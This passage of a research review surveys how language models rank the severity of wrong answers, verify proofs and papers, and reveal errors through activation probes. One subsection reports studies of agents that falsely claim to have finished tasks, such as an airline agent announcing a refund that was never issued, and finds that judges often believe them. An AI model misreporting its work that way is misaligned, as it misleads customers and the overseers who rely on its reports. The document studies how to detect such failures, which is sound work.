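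Yao and colleagues also report that GPT-4o did worse at judging its own answers, with accuracy about 20% lower than on answers from the other two models. They suggest having a different model judge. But their tables point to another explanation for much of the drop. GPT-4o's wrong biographies and wrong routes were hard for everyone to rank:

| Judge of GPT-4o's wrong answers (widest tenth) | Biographies | Routes | Commonsense |
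|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 57.8% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 59.3% | 57.6% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.0% | 57.2% | 73.2% |

Google's two Gemini models did no better than GPT-4o on the first two tasks. The model that wrote the answers was at a clear disadvantage only on the commonsense questions. GPT-4o also scored badly on its own crosswords (40%), but it made so few mistakes there that the figure seems to be based on about five pairs.

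### Training on wrong answers only

For the second experiment, Yao and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on wrong-over-wrong pairs using direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method for learning from preference pairs. DPO compares the model being trained with a frozen copy of the original. If A is the less wrong answer and B the more wrong one, the loss for a pair is:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(p_new(A) ÷ p_old(A)) − log(p_new(B) ÷ p_old(B)) ] )

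p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the trained model and the frozen copy give to the whole answer. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to a change. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss.

At the start, the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1, the bracket is 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, the bracket becomes 1.386. With β at 0.1, a typical value, the loss falls to about 0.626.

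The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. It falls even if both answers become less probable, as long as B drops further. The right answer doesn't appear in the formula, so any gain in right answers must be indirect. For example, habits that lead to shorter routes might also lead to the shortest route more often.

Each task had eight training runs of 4,000 pairs each. The pairs came either from Llama3-8B's own wrong answers or from those of all three models. The labels came from GPT-4o's comparisons of each pair in both orders, from its scores (using only the pairs with the widest half or widest tenth of score gaps), or directly from the proxy. The table compares the original model with the average of the eight runs. "Closeness" is the average proxy score of the answers that are still wrong. For biographies, an answer counts as right if its FActScore is above 0.9.

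| Task | Closeness | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswords | 0.466 → 0.523 | 0.555 → 0.587 | 0.235 → 0.222 |
| Biographies | 0.532 → 0.667 | 0.027 → 0.080 | 0.576 → 0.521 |
| Commonsense | 0.312 → 0.337 | 0.669 → 0.683 | 0.053 → 0.052 |
| Routes | 0.750 → 0.829 | 0.142 → 0.225 | 0.649 → 0.542 |

Averaged over the tasks, closeness rose by 0.074, accuracy rose by 0.045, and calibration error fell by 0.044. Most of the improvement came from biographies and routes, where the model writes its own answer. In one route problem, the original model found a route of length 6, while trained models found routes of length 5 and 4, and 4 is the shortest possible. Another trained model still answered 6, but its confidence fell from about 0.77 to 0.69, which is better calibrated because the answer was wrong.

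The smaller gains could easily be noise, because each test used only about a tenth of the questions (roughly 62 for most tasks and 38 for routes) and every run used the same random seed. Yao and colleagues also tried 81 combinations of training settings, tuning them on a separate set of questions with known answers. A developer without an answer key couldn't do this, and the paper warns that the results are sensitive to these settings.

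A higher proxy score also doesn't always mean a less harmful answer. One of the paper's examples of success is a biography of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was president of Brazil at the time of the experiment. The original model correctly wrote that he had taken office again in January 2023. The trained model left this out and wrote that he was being held in a federal prison. Most readers would probably prefer the original biography, but the trained model's had a higher FActScore, 0.925 against 0.836, because a larger share of its claims had support, and it counts as a right answer by the 0.9 rule.

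Ordinary training pairs, which prefer a right answer to a wrong one, usually worked better than wrong-over-wrong pairs. Yao and colleagues tested them on three of the tasks, leaving out biographies. The best set of right-over-wrong runs raised accuracy by an average of 13.4 points, compared with 7.4 for the best wrong-over-wrong run on each task. On crosswords, accuracy was 80.5% with right-over-wrong pairs and 59.7% with wrong-over-wrong pairs. The exception was routes, where training on right-over-wrong pairs from Llama3-8B's own answers raised accuracy only from 14.2% to 15.3%, while the best wrong-over-wrong run reached 29.2%. Wrong-over-wrong pairs ought to help most on tasks like this, because a model that is right one time in seven produces few right answers to train on, but the test had only 38 questions, which is too few to settle whether they do.

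A half-and-half mixture of wrong-over-wrong and right-over-wrong pairs gave the best calibration, reducing the error by 0.107 on average. That figure needs checking because its three route results are identical to those of a run without any right answers, which looks like a copying error in the October 2024 preprint. Two other mixtures reduced the error by 0.103 and 0.100, compared with at most 0.059 for right-over-wrong pairs alone, so adding wrong-over-wrong pairs probably does help. This suggests using them as a supplement when some right answers are available.

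### Does the order of severity matter?

Yao and colleagues attribute the gains to the model learning to distinguish degrees of wrongness. If so, more accurate labels should produce larger gains. Suppose GPT-4o labels 70% of the pairs correctly. The other 30% push the model in the wrong direction and cancel out an equal number of correct ones, which leaves a net push of 40%. The proxy's labels are correct by definition, so they should push the model about two and a half times as hard. The actual gains hardly differ:

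| Source of the labels | Runs per task | Gain in closeness | Gain in accuracy | Fall in calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 | 0.071 | 0.045 | 0.040 |
| Proxy | 2 | 0.084 | 0.045 | 0.056 |

In the paper's own analysis, too, more accurate labels went with slightly larger gains in closeness, but had no significant relationship with accuracy or calibration. For biographies, however, more accurate labels went with larger gains on all three measures.

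The comparison isn't entirely fair, because GPT-4o's scored labels cover only pairs with wide gaps, while the proxy's labels include pairs that are nearly equal, such as two biographies with FActScores of 0.61 and 0.60. Learning which of those is better probably helps a model little. GPT-4o's labels may also reflect something useful that the proxy doesn't measure, such as sound working in an answer with a wrong total. Results on an unfamiliar task give this second explanation some support. When models trained on routes attempted maximum-flow problems, which involve finding how much can pass through a network, the closeness of their wrong answers rose from 0.112 to an average of 0.34 with GPT-4o's labels, but only to 0.18 with the proxy's.

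Repeating the training on the same pairs, with the preferred answer in each chosen at random, would help separate these explanations. If accuracy still rose by four or five points, the ranking by severity would not be responsible. The gain might instead come from extra practice with the question format, or from choosing the best of 81 settings. The October 2024 preprint doesn't report such a run. It does compare the trained models with the original one, but that comparison can't show whether a gain came from the ranking or from other effects of training.

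Other results in the appendix suggest that the benefit is fragile. Wrong-over-wrong training lowered accuracy in seven of eight runs on MedMCQA (medical exam questions) and SciBench (university science problems), mostly by less than two points. Yao and colleagues had no proxy for these tasks and describe them as lacking clear distinctions among wrong answers. They also tried four alternatives to DPO on the route problems, without retuning the settings. The model collapsed in all six runs with one alternative and in four of six with another. The remaining two left it worse than before training.

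The experiment is decent evidence that training only on wrong answers can improve a small model on some tasks, but much weaker evidence that the model learned which errors are worse. Later work has used other controls to study the separate question of how near misses affect a model when used as training data.

### Whether models grade errors as people do

Later studies compare models' judgements of severity with people's directly, instead of relying on a proxy.

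The 2025 comparison of errors in image descriptions, which the first section described for GPT-4o, also covered several other models. Most of them penalised the wrong gender heavily, as people did, but penalised the wrong colour much less than people did. Only ByteDance's Doubao ranked the four types of error in the same order as people, though it separated them less clearly. DeepSeek-V3, which can't process images, agreed most closely with human ratings overall. It agreed more closely than models that can process images, even with the ratings of people who had seen the picture.

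The overall severity of an answer might be easier to judge than the severity of each claim in it. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions about images by comparing four automatic measures of hallucination with the judgements of human annotators. Kappa measures agreement, with 0 being chance and 1 being perfect. The last column gives the share of human-identified hallucinations that each measure caught.

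| Measure | Kappa | Hallucinations caught |
|---|---|---|
| One score from 0 to 10 for the whole answer, from an LLM judge | 0.55 | 75% |
| A yes-or-no decision on the whole answer | 0.48 | 91% |
| Share of claims that fail a rule-based check | 0.34 | 90% |
| Average severity of the claims, from an LLM judge | 0.29 | 83% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that people judge the severity of hallucinations by overall impression, which a single graded score captures better than a count of faulty claims. The table is weaker evidence for this than it might seem, because figures such as the share of hallucinations caught require a yes-or-no label from the annotators. These results mainly show how well each measure detects a hallucination, not whether people and the judge would agree on which of two hallucinations is worse. The graded score also missed a quarter of the hallucinations, so it would be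 a poor choice for screening answers where missing an error could have serious consequences.

Exam marking is a better test of grading, because examiners routinely give partial credit. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) uses case problems from German law. Answers follow a fixed structure in which the student states the rule that might apply, defines its terms, applies them to the facts and draws a conclusion. The marking scheme awards up to 100 points across ten criteria, only one of which is the correctness of the result, so an answer with the wrong conclusion can pass if most of its reasoning is sound. The main judge was GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, which was given the problem, a reference solution and the answer to be marked.

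Human examiners' marks vary too much to be a very stable standard. Nagl and colleagues cite a German study by Hufeld in which 23 examiners marked the same 15 beginners' exams on the usual scale of 0 to 18. The highest and lowest marks for an answer were 6.47 points apart on average, and only 42% of the marks were within one point of that answer's mean. The pass mark is 4 points, so differences this large could decide whether a student passes.

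To check the judge, Nagl and colleagues had three people mark each of 45 solutions without knowing who or what had written it. A third of the solutions came from people working without AI, a third from people working with it and a third from language models. The judge's marks correlated with the human marks at 0.76, with a kappa of 0.60. Two of the six judges they tested passed a statistical test of whether a model could replace a single human reviewer, but only on the solutions written by people.

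These results are much better than GPT-4o's on the wrong-over-wrong pairs, but the task was easier in two ways. The judge had a model solution and a detailed marking scheme, while GPT-4o had only the question and the answers. The 45 solutions also ranged from good to bad, and a judge can reach a high correlation by separating good from bad without ranking the bad ones correctly. Comparing the two experiments directly would require the correlation among the failing solutions alone.

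## Finding the faulty part of a partly wrong answer

A judge that ranks answers well may still be unable to identify their errors. This matters most for partly wrong answers, because discarding a whole answer over one bad step wastes the good steps, but keeping it is safe only if someone knows which step to fix. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where experts can usually agree on where a solution goes wrong.

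### Four versions of the task

Suppose a child weighs 20 kg and may have 15 mg of paracetamol per kilogram in each dose, up to four times a day. The syrup contains 24 mg per millilitre. A model works out the daily maximum like this:

1. Each dose is 15 × 20 = 300 mg.
2. The child may have four doses a day.
3. The daily maximum is 4 × 300 = 1,500 mg.
4. At 24 mg per millilitre, that is 62.5 ml of syrup.

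Researchers set verifiers four different tasks on answers like this one.

| Task | What the verifier returns | Correct response here |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer verdict | Right or wrong | Wrong |
| First wrong step | A step number, or "no error" | Step 3 |
| Label for every step | Right or wrong for each step | 1 and 2 right, 3 wrong, 4 depends on the rule |
| Faulty passage | A quotation from the text | "4 × 300 = 1,500 mg" |

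Step 4 divides correctly but starts from a wrong number. Some benchmarks count every step that depends on an earlier mistake as wrong, so the number of wrong steps can be much larger than the number of mistakes.

A verifier can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. If it rejects this answer because it marks step 1 as wrong, it gets full credit for the verdict, even though step 1 is correct and it missed the actual error. Asking for the first wrong step prevents this. For texts without numbered steps, such as scientific papers, asking for the passage that contains the error does the same.

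### Scoring a verifier that accepts nearly everything

The true positive rate is the share of correct answers that a verifier accepts, and the true negative rate is the share of flawed answers that it rejects. Accuracy combines the two, so a very poor verifier can still have high accuracy. In this invented example, two verifiers check 100 solutions, of which 80 are correct and 20 are flawed.

| | Lenient verifier | Careful verifier |
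|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 76 of 80 (95%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |
| Flawed solutions rejected | 1 of 20 (5%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Plain accuracy | 77% | 75% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 75% |
| Balanced F1 | 9.5% | 75% |

The lenient verifier has the higher plain accuracy, although it misses 19 of the 20 flawed solutions. The last two rows correct for this by giving both rates equal weight:

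balanced accuracy = (true positive rate + true negative rate) ÷ 2

balanced F1 = 2 × true positive rate × true negative rate ÷ (true positive rate + true negative rate)

Balanced F1 is the harsher measure because it stays close to the lower of the true positive and true negative rates. When the task is to find the first wrong step, a flawed solution counts as a true negative only if the verifier identifies that step.

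### The first benchmarks

Tyen and colleagues (2024) tested models separately on finding a mistake and correcting it. On logical tasks such as sorting words, models often failed to find the first wrong step, but they were much better at correcting the answer once told where that step was.

Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, considered word sorting too far from what people use models for. Their benchmark, ReaLMistake, contains 900 responses from GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B to three more realistic tasks, such as checking a claim against evidence. Experts labelled each response as correct or faulty, and 12 models tried to do the same. The best models missed most of the errors. Detection was measured with the standard F1 score, which combines the share of faulty responses caught with the share of flagged responses that were faulty. On GPT-4's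 fact-checking responses, a later version of GPT-4 scored 20.8 out of 100, compared with 95.5 for human experts. Taking a majority vote over several attempts didn't help.

ProcessBench, which Zheng, Zhang and colleagues also published in 2024, made finding the first wrong step the standard task in mathematics. Its problems range from primary-school arithmetic to olympiad level, and most have a single final answer. A verifier can therefore do much of the task by solving the problem itself and comparing results. GPT-4o may have judged the crosswords in the previous section this way.

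### Competition mathematics

That shortcut is less useful for proofs, where the whole argument is the answer. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested verifiers on solutions to 80 problems from recent competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions. Human experts spent over 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions, and marked 780 as wrong. Under their strict standard, a step fails if it rests on an earlier mistake or lacks sufficient justification.

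Pandit and colleagues tested 29 verifiers. Most were general models with instructions to check the solution. The others were process reward models, which developers train specifically to score each step. These are some of the balanced F1 scores:

| Verifier | Whole solution | Every step | First wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.5 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 83.7 | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 83.1 | 52.5 |
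| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.4 | 60.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 64.9 | 35.5 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28.2 | 18.4 | 2.5 |

Llama-3.3-70B is a real example of the lenient verifier. It accepted about 98% of the correct solutions and found the first error in about 1% of the flawed ones. These rates follow from its balanced accuracy of 49.4% on the first wrong step, which on its own looks like random guessing, and its balanced F1 of 2.5. The other weak verifiers also marked almost every step as correct.

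Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, the best result at the time. Its score of 37.3 on this benchmark shows that a high score on ProcessBench doesn't carry over. The problems here were harder, stronger models wrote the solutions, the standard was stricter, and 78.5% of the questions were open-ended, compared with about 10% on ProcessBench. The two scores alone don't show which of these differences mattered most.

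A balanced F1 of 37.3 is better than random guessing would achieve when the task is to name the first wrong step. A guesser who answered "no error" half the time and otherwise picked one of about nine steps at random would be right on about 5% of the flawed solutions and have a balanced F1 of about 10. Pandit and colleagues describe 37.3 as significantly below random guessing because they assume that a guesser would be right half the time on flawed solutions as well as correct ones.

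GPT-5's results show how much harder it is to locate an error than to detect one. When it labelled every step, the same labels earned it 89.5 for judging whether the whole solution was correct and 75.7 for identifying the first wrong step. Its score for the first wrong step was lower, at 69.7, when it was asked for the step number directly, which is the figure in the table. Labelling every step also raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for the first wrong step from 52.5 to 62.8, but it lowered the score of Seed-OSS-36B, a smaller model from ByteDance, from 45.2 to 33.6. Labelling each step probably makes a verifier read more closely, which helps only if it is able to judge the steps.

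Many of the missed errors were claims with too little support. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro needed to show that two polynomials were identical but showed only that they were equal at a single point. That isn't enough, because different polynomials can be equal at a point, as x and x² are at 1. The human experts caught the gap, but Seed-OSS-36B marked the step as correct without mentioning it.

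### Rejecting a proof for the right reason

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to university mathematics and measured how often verifiers reach a correct verdict for a wrong reason. Its verification benchmark contains 888 proofs written by models, each with an expert analysis. A verifier gives a verdict on each proof and explains it, and gpt-oss-120b compares the explanation with the expert analysis. Human reviewers agreed with gpt-oss-120b's comparisons 96.7% of the time.

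| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Rejected for a matching reason | Balanced F1, verdict only | Balanced F1, with reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% | 54.4 | 51.0 |
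| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 95.2% | 38.7% | 30.7% | 55.0 | 46.4 |

The best score with reasons included is DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 65.1, practically level with GPT-5.5's. In about a quarter of its rejections of flawed proofs, GPT-5.5 gave an explanation that didn't match the experts'. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected far fewer flawed proofs, but over 90% of those rejections had a matching reason. So a reader could trust Claude Opus 4.8's objections more than GPT-5.5's to show where a proof fails, but could trust its approvals less.

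These scores probably understate how well the models would do on ordinary proofs. Kong and colleagues ran Intern-S2-Preview-35B on each candidate proof several times and kept those on which its verdicts varied. This removed the obvious cases and may have put that model at a particular disadvantage.

The experts also sorted errors by severity. A fatal error invalidates the argument, while a recoverable one, such as a slip in notation, needs only a small correction. Kong and colleagues adopted this distinction because the first error in a proof often isn't the one that invalidates it. A verifier that stops at the first wrong step, as on ProcessBench, may report a typo and never reach the fatal error.

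In the error analysis, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it treated something harmless, such as a conventional omission or unusual notation, as a substantive error. It also accepted 112 flawed proofs. Intern-S2-Preview-35B rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 flawed ones. Making a verifier stricter therefore leads it to accept fewer flawed proofs but reject more valid ones, unless it can also distinguish substantive errors from harmless features.

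Of the 112 flawed proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted, 74 contained faulty reasoning, such as an unjustified leap, and 25 had structural problems, such as an incomplete argument. Kong and colleagues conclude that verifiers struggle with faults that require looking at the argument as a whole. They may be right, but these counts can't establish that unless we also know how many flawed proofs of each type the benchmark contains. If two thirds of all flawed proofs contained faulty reasoning, a verifier that missed errors at random would produce a similar pattern.

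Writing proofs and checking them were partly separate skills. On 31 problems that appeared in both halves of the benchmark, models that wrote better proofs also rejected more flawed proofs, with a rank correlation of 0.78 across 11 models. But they also tended to reject more valid proofs, so the correlation between proof writing and balanced F1 was only 0.21.

### Small models and better prompts

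Checking proofs might not require the largest models if it is a different skill from writing them. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models on three sets of competition proofs that human experts had graded. The models had to judge only whether each proof was correct. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for the much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

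This seems more optimistic than the results on university proofs, but the choice of measure explains much of the difference. In the table above, GPT-5.5 and Intern-S2-Preview-35B have verdict-only balanced F1 scores of 76.0 and 55.0. Their balanced accuracies are about 76% and 67%, a gap of only 9 points. Balanced accuracy lets a small model make up for missed errors by accepting nearly all the correct proofs. Naik and colleagues found the same weakness: on average, the smaller models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than the large ones, while the rates at which they rejected correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. (Their paper calls an accepted flawed proof a "false negative". In the terms used here, it would be a false positive.)

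The smaller models were also less consistent. Naik and colleagues had each model judge each proof three times and counted how often all three verdicts agreed. The smaller models' agreement rates were up to 25 points lower. A verifier this inconsistent can be fairly accurate on average and still be hard to rely on for any single proof.

The wording of the prompt made a large difference for every model. One of the three prompts told the verifier to check the proof strictly, step by step. This prompt made models more likely to reject correct proofs and reduced GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points in one setting.

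Naik and colleagues read through the smaller models' mistakes to see why errors went undetected, and found two common patterns. Sometimes the verifier repeated the flawed reasoning and accepted it. Other times it filled in a missing argument itself, then accepted the proof as if the argument had been there. One of their prompts uses this second pattern by telling the model to repair the proof and to reject it if it needed any repairs.

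An automated search produced 12 prompts for finding different kinds of fault. With at least one of these prompts, gpt-oss-120B found the right error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs, compared with 108 using the strictest prompt alone. This is good evidence that the model can recognise these errors when a prompt directs it to them, but weaker evidence that it would find them in practice. The search had tuned the prompts on the same 140 proofs, and GPT-5 Mini had written the descriptions of the errors, of which people checked only 15. Some of the prompts also rejected more than a third of the correct proofs, so a user would often get conflicting reports from the 12 prompts and have to decide which to believe.

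The final method deals with this by voting. It runs 12 checks using eight prompts, and accepts a proof if it passes at least eight checks. On one set of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% and its consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%, which made it about as accurate as the large models. But the large models used only one prompt per verdict, and voting might have improved them too.

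Repeated checking doesn't always help. Pandit and colleagues took a majority vote over as many as 16 quick attempts by gpt-oss-20B with the same prompt and saw no meaningful gain, probably because the majority misses an error whenever most attempts do. Letting the model reason for longer before answering did help. Kong and colleagues used a stricter rule for a verifier they had trained on expert labels, accepting a proof only if it passed all eight checks. The share of flawed proofs rejected rose from 77.0% to 85.0%, while the share of valid proofs accepted fell only from 81.4% to 79.4%. With this rule, the verifier's balanced F1 was 82.1 on a held-out set, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5, although the set had only 94 proofs and the score covers only the verdict.

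### Scientific papers

A research paper is much longer than a proof and has no numbered steps. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) took papers accepted at a large machine learning conference and had GPT 5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite one or more passages in each so that a central claim no longer held. The benchmark has 713 altered papers. Five models then read each paper and listed up to ten suspicious passages, most serious first.

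GPT 5 did best. It ranked the inserted error first in 9.0% of the papers, among its first three choices in 19.2%, and among its choices overall, up to ten, in 39.1%. With the same limit of ten passages, DeepSeek's model found the error in 35.2% of the papers, and the other three models found it in 19.8% to 23.4%. GPT 5 usually returned eight or nine passages, so a reviewer who checked all of them would read about 22 passages for each inserted error found. Some of the other passages may have been real mistakes already in the papers, which this design can't count. The design also includes no unaltered papers, so it doesn't measure how often a model reports an error when there is none.

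To keep only difficult errors, Xi and colleagues had each model search for the errors it had inserted, and discarded those it found. Only about 5% of GPT 5's errors and 32% of Gemini's survived all the filters. The 39.1% is therefore a poor guide to how many ordinary mistakes GPT 5 would catch. In the main test, GPT 5 found 30.9% of the errors that it had inserted and then missed. The main test used different instructions and more lenient scoring, but the result still suggests that a second search is worth making.

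### Research agents and false reports of success

An agent is a model that takes actions, such as searching the web or changing a booking, so checking one means checking a long record of those actions. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, took records and final reports from agents that research a question online, and inserted one fault into a copy of each. A judge scored the original and the copy separately, and succeeded if it scored the original higher.

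The best success rates were 45.7% for faults in reasoning, 54.5% for faults in tool use and 47.5% for faults in reports. As with GPT-4o's scores in the previous section, ties count as failures, so these rates aren't necessarily worse than chance. Qwen3-32B, which succeeded on none of the 140 reasoning faults, must have given most of the pairs the same score.

Showing the judge only the altered step or passage, instead of the whole record, helped a lot. GPT-5.4's success rate on reasoning faults rose from 22.9% to 56.4% when it gave a single overall score, and Qwen3-32B's rose from 0% to 34.3%. A few faults, such as drifting off topic, were easier to see in the whole text. The gain would probably be smaller in actual use, because nobody would know which step to show the judge. It would have to check every step, and each sound one could cause a false alarm.

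In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied a simpler fault, in which an agent says it has finished a task when it hasn't. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that a refund is on its way, but the database has no record of it. Of 1,730 failed customer-service tasks, Advani classed 616 (36%) as false successes of this kind.

Five models then judged whether agents had completed their tasks. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is chance. The best result was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 after Advani had removed the agent's closing message. Judges tended to accept confident closing messages whether or not the agent had done the work. All five judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

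A simple program that learned from word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. If a company could review only a tenth of the conversations, this program would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But it relies on how false reports in these particular settings tend to be worded, without checking whether the refund exists, and its score fell to 0.69 or less when it moved between airline and retail tasks.

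Advani also reports that judges scored only 0.54 on a second benchmark, AppWorld, but that score doesn't show that they judged badly. The agent had failed every task in this comparison, and the two groups differed only in whether it admitted failing. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed the task, so a perfect judge would answer "no" for both groups and score about 0.5.

### Are smaller or more plausible errors harder to find?

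Larger errors and less plausible ones are probably easier to detect, although most of these benchmarks don't sort errors by size or plausibility. The most direct evidence on size comes from the crosswords in the previous section, where GPT-4o was much better at telling the correct solution from one with three wrong blanks than from one with a single wrong blank.

The evidence on plausibility is less direct. Pandit and colleagues found that every verifier they compared caught mistakes most easily when they came from Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three solvers. A stronger model's mistakes may be more convincing, but a stronger model also goes wrong mainly on harder problems, where any solution is harder to check.

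Xi and colleagues found a similar pattern in scientific papers. The three models that hadn't inserted any errors all did worse on GPT 5's errors than on Gemini's:

| Model | Gemini's errors found | GPT 5's errors found |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 39.3% | 28.3% |
| Grok 4 | 25.9% | 19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.0% | 15.5% |

GPT 5 may write subtler errors than Gemini, or it may just have removed more of the easy ones when it filtered its own work.

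Size here means how much of the answer is wrong, not how serious the error is. Serious errors weren't reliably easier to find. Every error in the altered papers was meant to undermine a central claim, and the best model still missed most of them. An agent that never issued a refund has failed completely, yet judges often believed it. GPT-5.5 also rejected dozens of valid proofs over trivial matters. A missing case or database entry is harder to notice than an odd choice of notation because it doesn't appear in the text.

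Wang's judges in the ERRORQUAKE pilot caught every serious error, but they were judging short factual answers with little correct material around the mistake. In the results on research agents, judges found many more of the same faults when they saw the faulty step alone, which suggests that surrounding text makes faults harder to find.

A better-controlled test would take one correct solution and produce several versions with errors of different size and plausibility, keeping the problem, length and tone the same. It would also include unaltered copies to measure how often a model reports an error where there is none. This would separate the effect of an error's subtlety from the effect of the problem's difficulty, which the comparisons between solvers can't do.

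## Whether a model can recognise errors in its own answers

The verifiers in the previous section mostly checked text that they hadn't written. A model that could find errors in its own answers could correct them, or at least warn the reader, before anyone relied on the answers. Researchers look for this ability by searching the model's internal activity for signs that an answer is wrong, or by asking the model to check the answer.

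### Reading errors from a model's activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are its activations, or hidden states. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on them. To build one that detects errors, they collect many of the model's answers, label each as right or wrong, and fit a formula that predicts the label from the activations. The simplest kind gives each activation h a weight w:

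estimated chance of error = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + constant)

As in the DPO formula, σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The language model itself doesn't change.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested probes on small models from the Mistral and Llama families. They found that the sign of a right or wrong answer is clearest at the token that gives the answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". A probe that read this token in Mistral-7B's answers to trivia questions had an AUROC of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. A measure based on token probabilities scored 0.75, and asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.74. On mathematics, the three scores were 0.92, 0.71 and 0.60. The probe's lead over token probabilities was smaller for Llama-3-8B, with scores of 0.83 against 0.79 on trivia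 and 0.95 against 0.89 on mathematics.

The probes carried over poorly from one task to another. Most still had an AUROC above 0.5 on a new task, but token probability usually did about as well without any training. Transfer was probably even weaker than these scores suggest, because Orgad and colleagues counted reliably backwards predictions as a success, so an AUROC of 0.3 became 0.7. Transfer worked better between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that these models have several internal markers of truth, each tied to a kind of task.

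Later work mostly supports this. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) found that the activation patterns marking correct answers had almost nothing in common across three question sets, although this varied between models. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) looked for a cleaner marker for computer code. They introduced a single fault into each of a set of correct programs, for example by changing a + b to a − b, so that the two versions differed only in that fault. On one benchmark, the resulting marker separated these pairs very accurately but didn't help to rank programs that models had written. A detector that works on artificial partial errors may therefore fail on errors that models make.

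Orgad and colleagues also tested whether activations reveal the type of error. They had each model answer every trivia question 30 times, sorted the questions by the pattern of answers, and trained probes to recognise each pattern from a single answer.

| Pattern over 30 answers | AUROC across four models |
|---|---|
| More than ten different answers | 0.84–0.90 |
| Refuses at least half the time | 0.85–0.88 |
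| Right at least half the time | 0.81–0.88 |
| A right and a wrong answer about equally often | 0.61–0.68 |
| The same wrong answer at least half the time | 0.59–0.67 |

These types describe how consistently a model gives an answer, not how wrong the answer is. A model that answers "4.1 grams" thirty times and one that answers "7 grams" thirty times both belong in the last row. That row also has the lowest scores, which is a problem because a user who asks again will probably get the same wrong answer and take it as confirmation.

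The evidence on confident errors is mixed. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Probes, which read the model's activations, scored 0.80 to 0.94, while methods based on the model's output, including asking it, scored 0.44 to 0.64. On ordinary factual questions, asking the model worked about as well as probing. But *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that false answers can produce activations similar to those of true ones if they rest on a real association, such as giving the city where a scientist worked as her birthplace. In Llama-3-8B, the activations at the person's name were about as strong for these answers as for true ones, and weaker for false answers with no such association. The probes on TruthfulQA may have learned to recognise popular misconceptions, which wouldn't help them detect errors like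 the birthplace one.

A probe can also score well while adding little to what can be learned without reading the model's activations. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, first built a detector from the question, the text of the answer, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers, and then added activations. For Llama-3.1-8B, adding activations raised the AUROC by 0.039 on multiple-choice cybersecurity questions, but by only 0.004 when the model had to recall catalogue numbers for software weaknesses and methods of attack. The second gain was small partly because there was little room for improvement. For the other model in the study, the catalogue number alone was enough to reach an AUROC of 0.98.

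### Do activations show how wrong an answer is?

No published study appears to have tested whether activations show how wrong a wrong answer is, although several have come close.

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, asked Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to add three-digit numbers and read its activations just before it answered. One probe predicted the first digit the model was about to write, and another predicted the first digit of the correct sum. Both were right more than 90% of the time, even though the model's answer was wrong in half of the cases. For 327 + 471, which is 798, the probes might predict a 6 for the model's answer and a 7 for the correct one, which would mean the answer was going to be about 100 too low. The probes could therefore be used in principle to estimate the size of an error, but Sun and colleagues used them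 only to predict whether the answer would be right, with about 90% accuracy.

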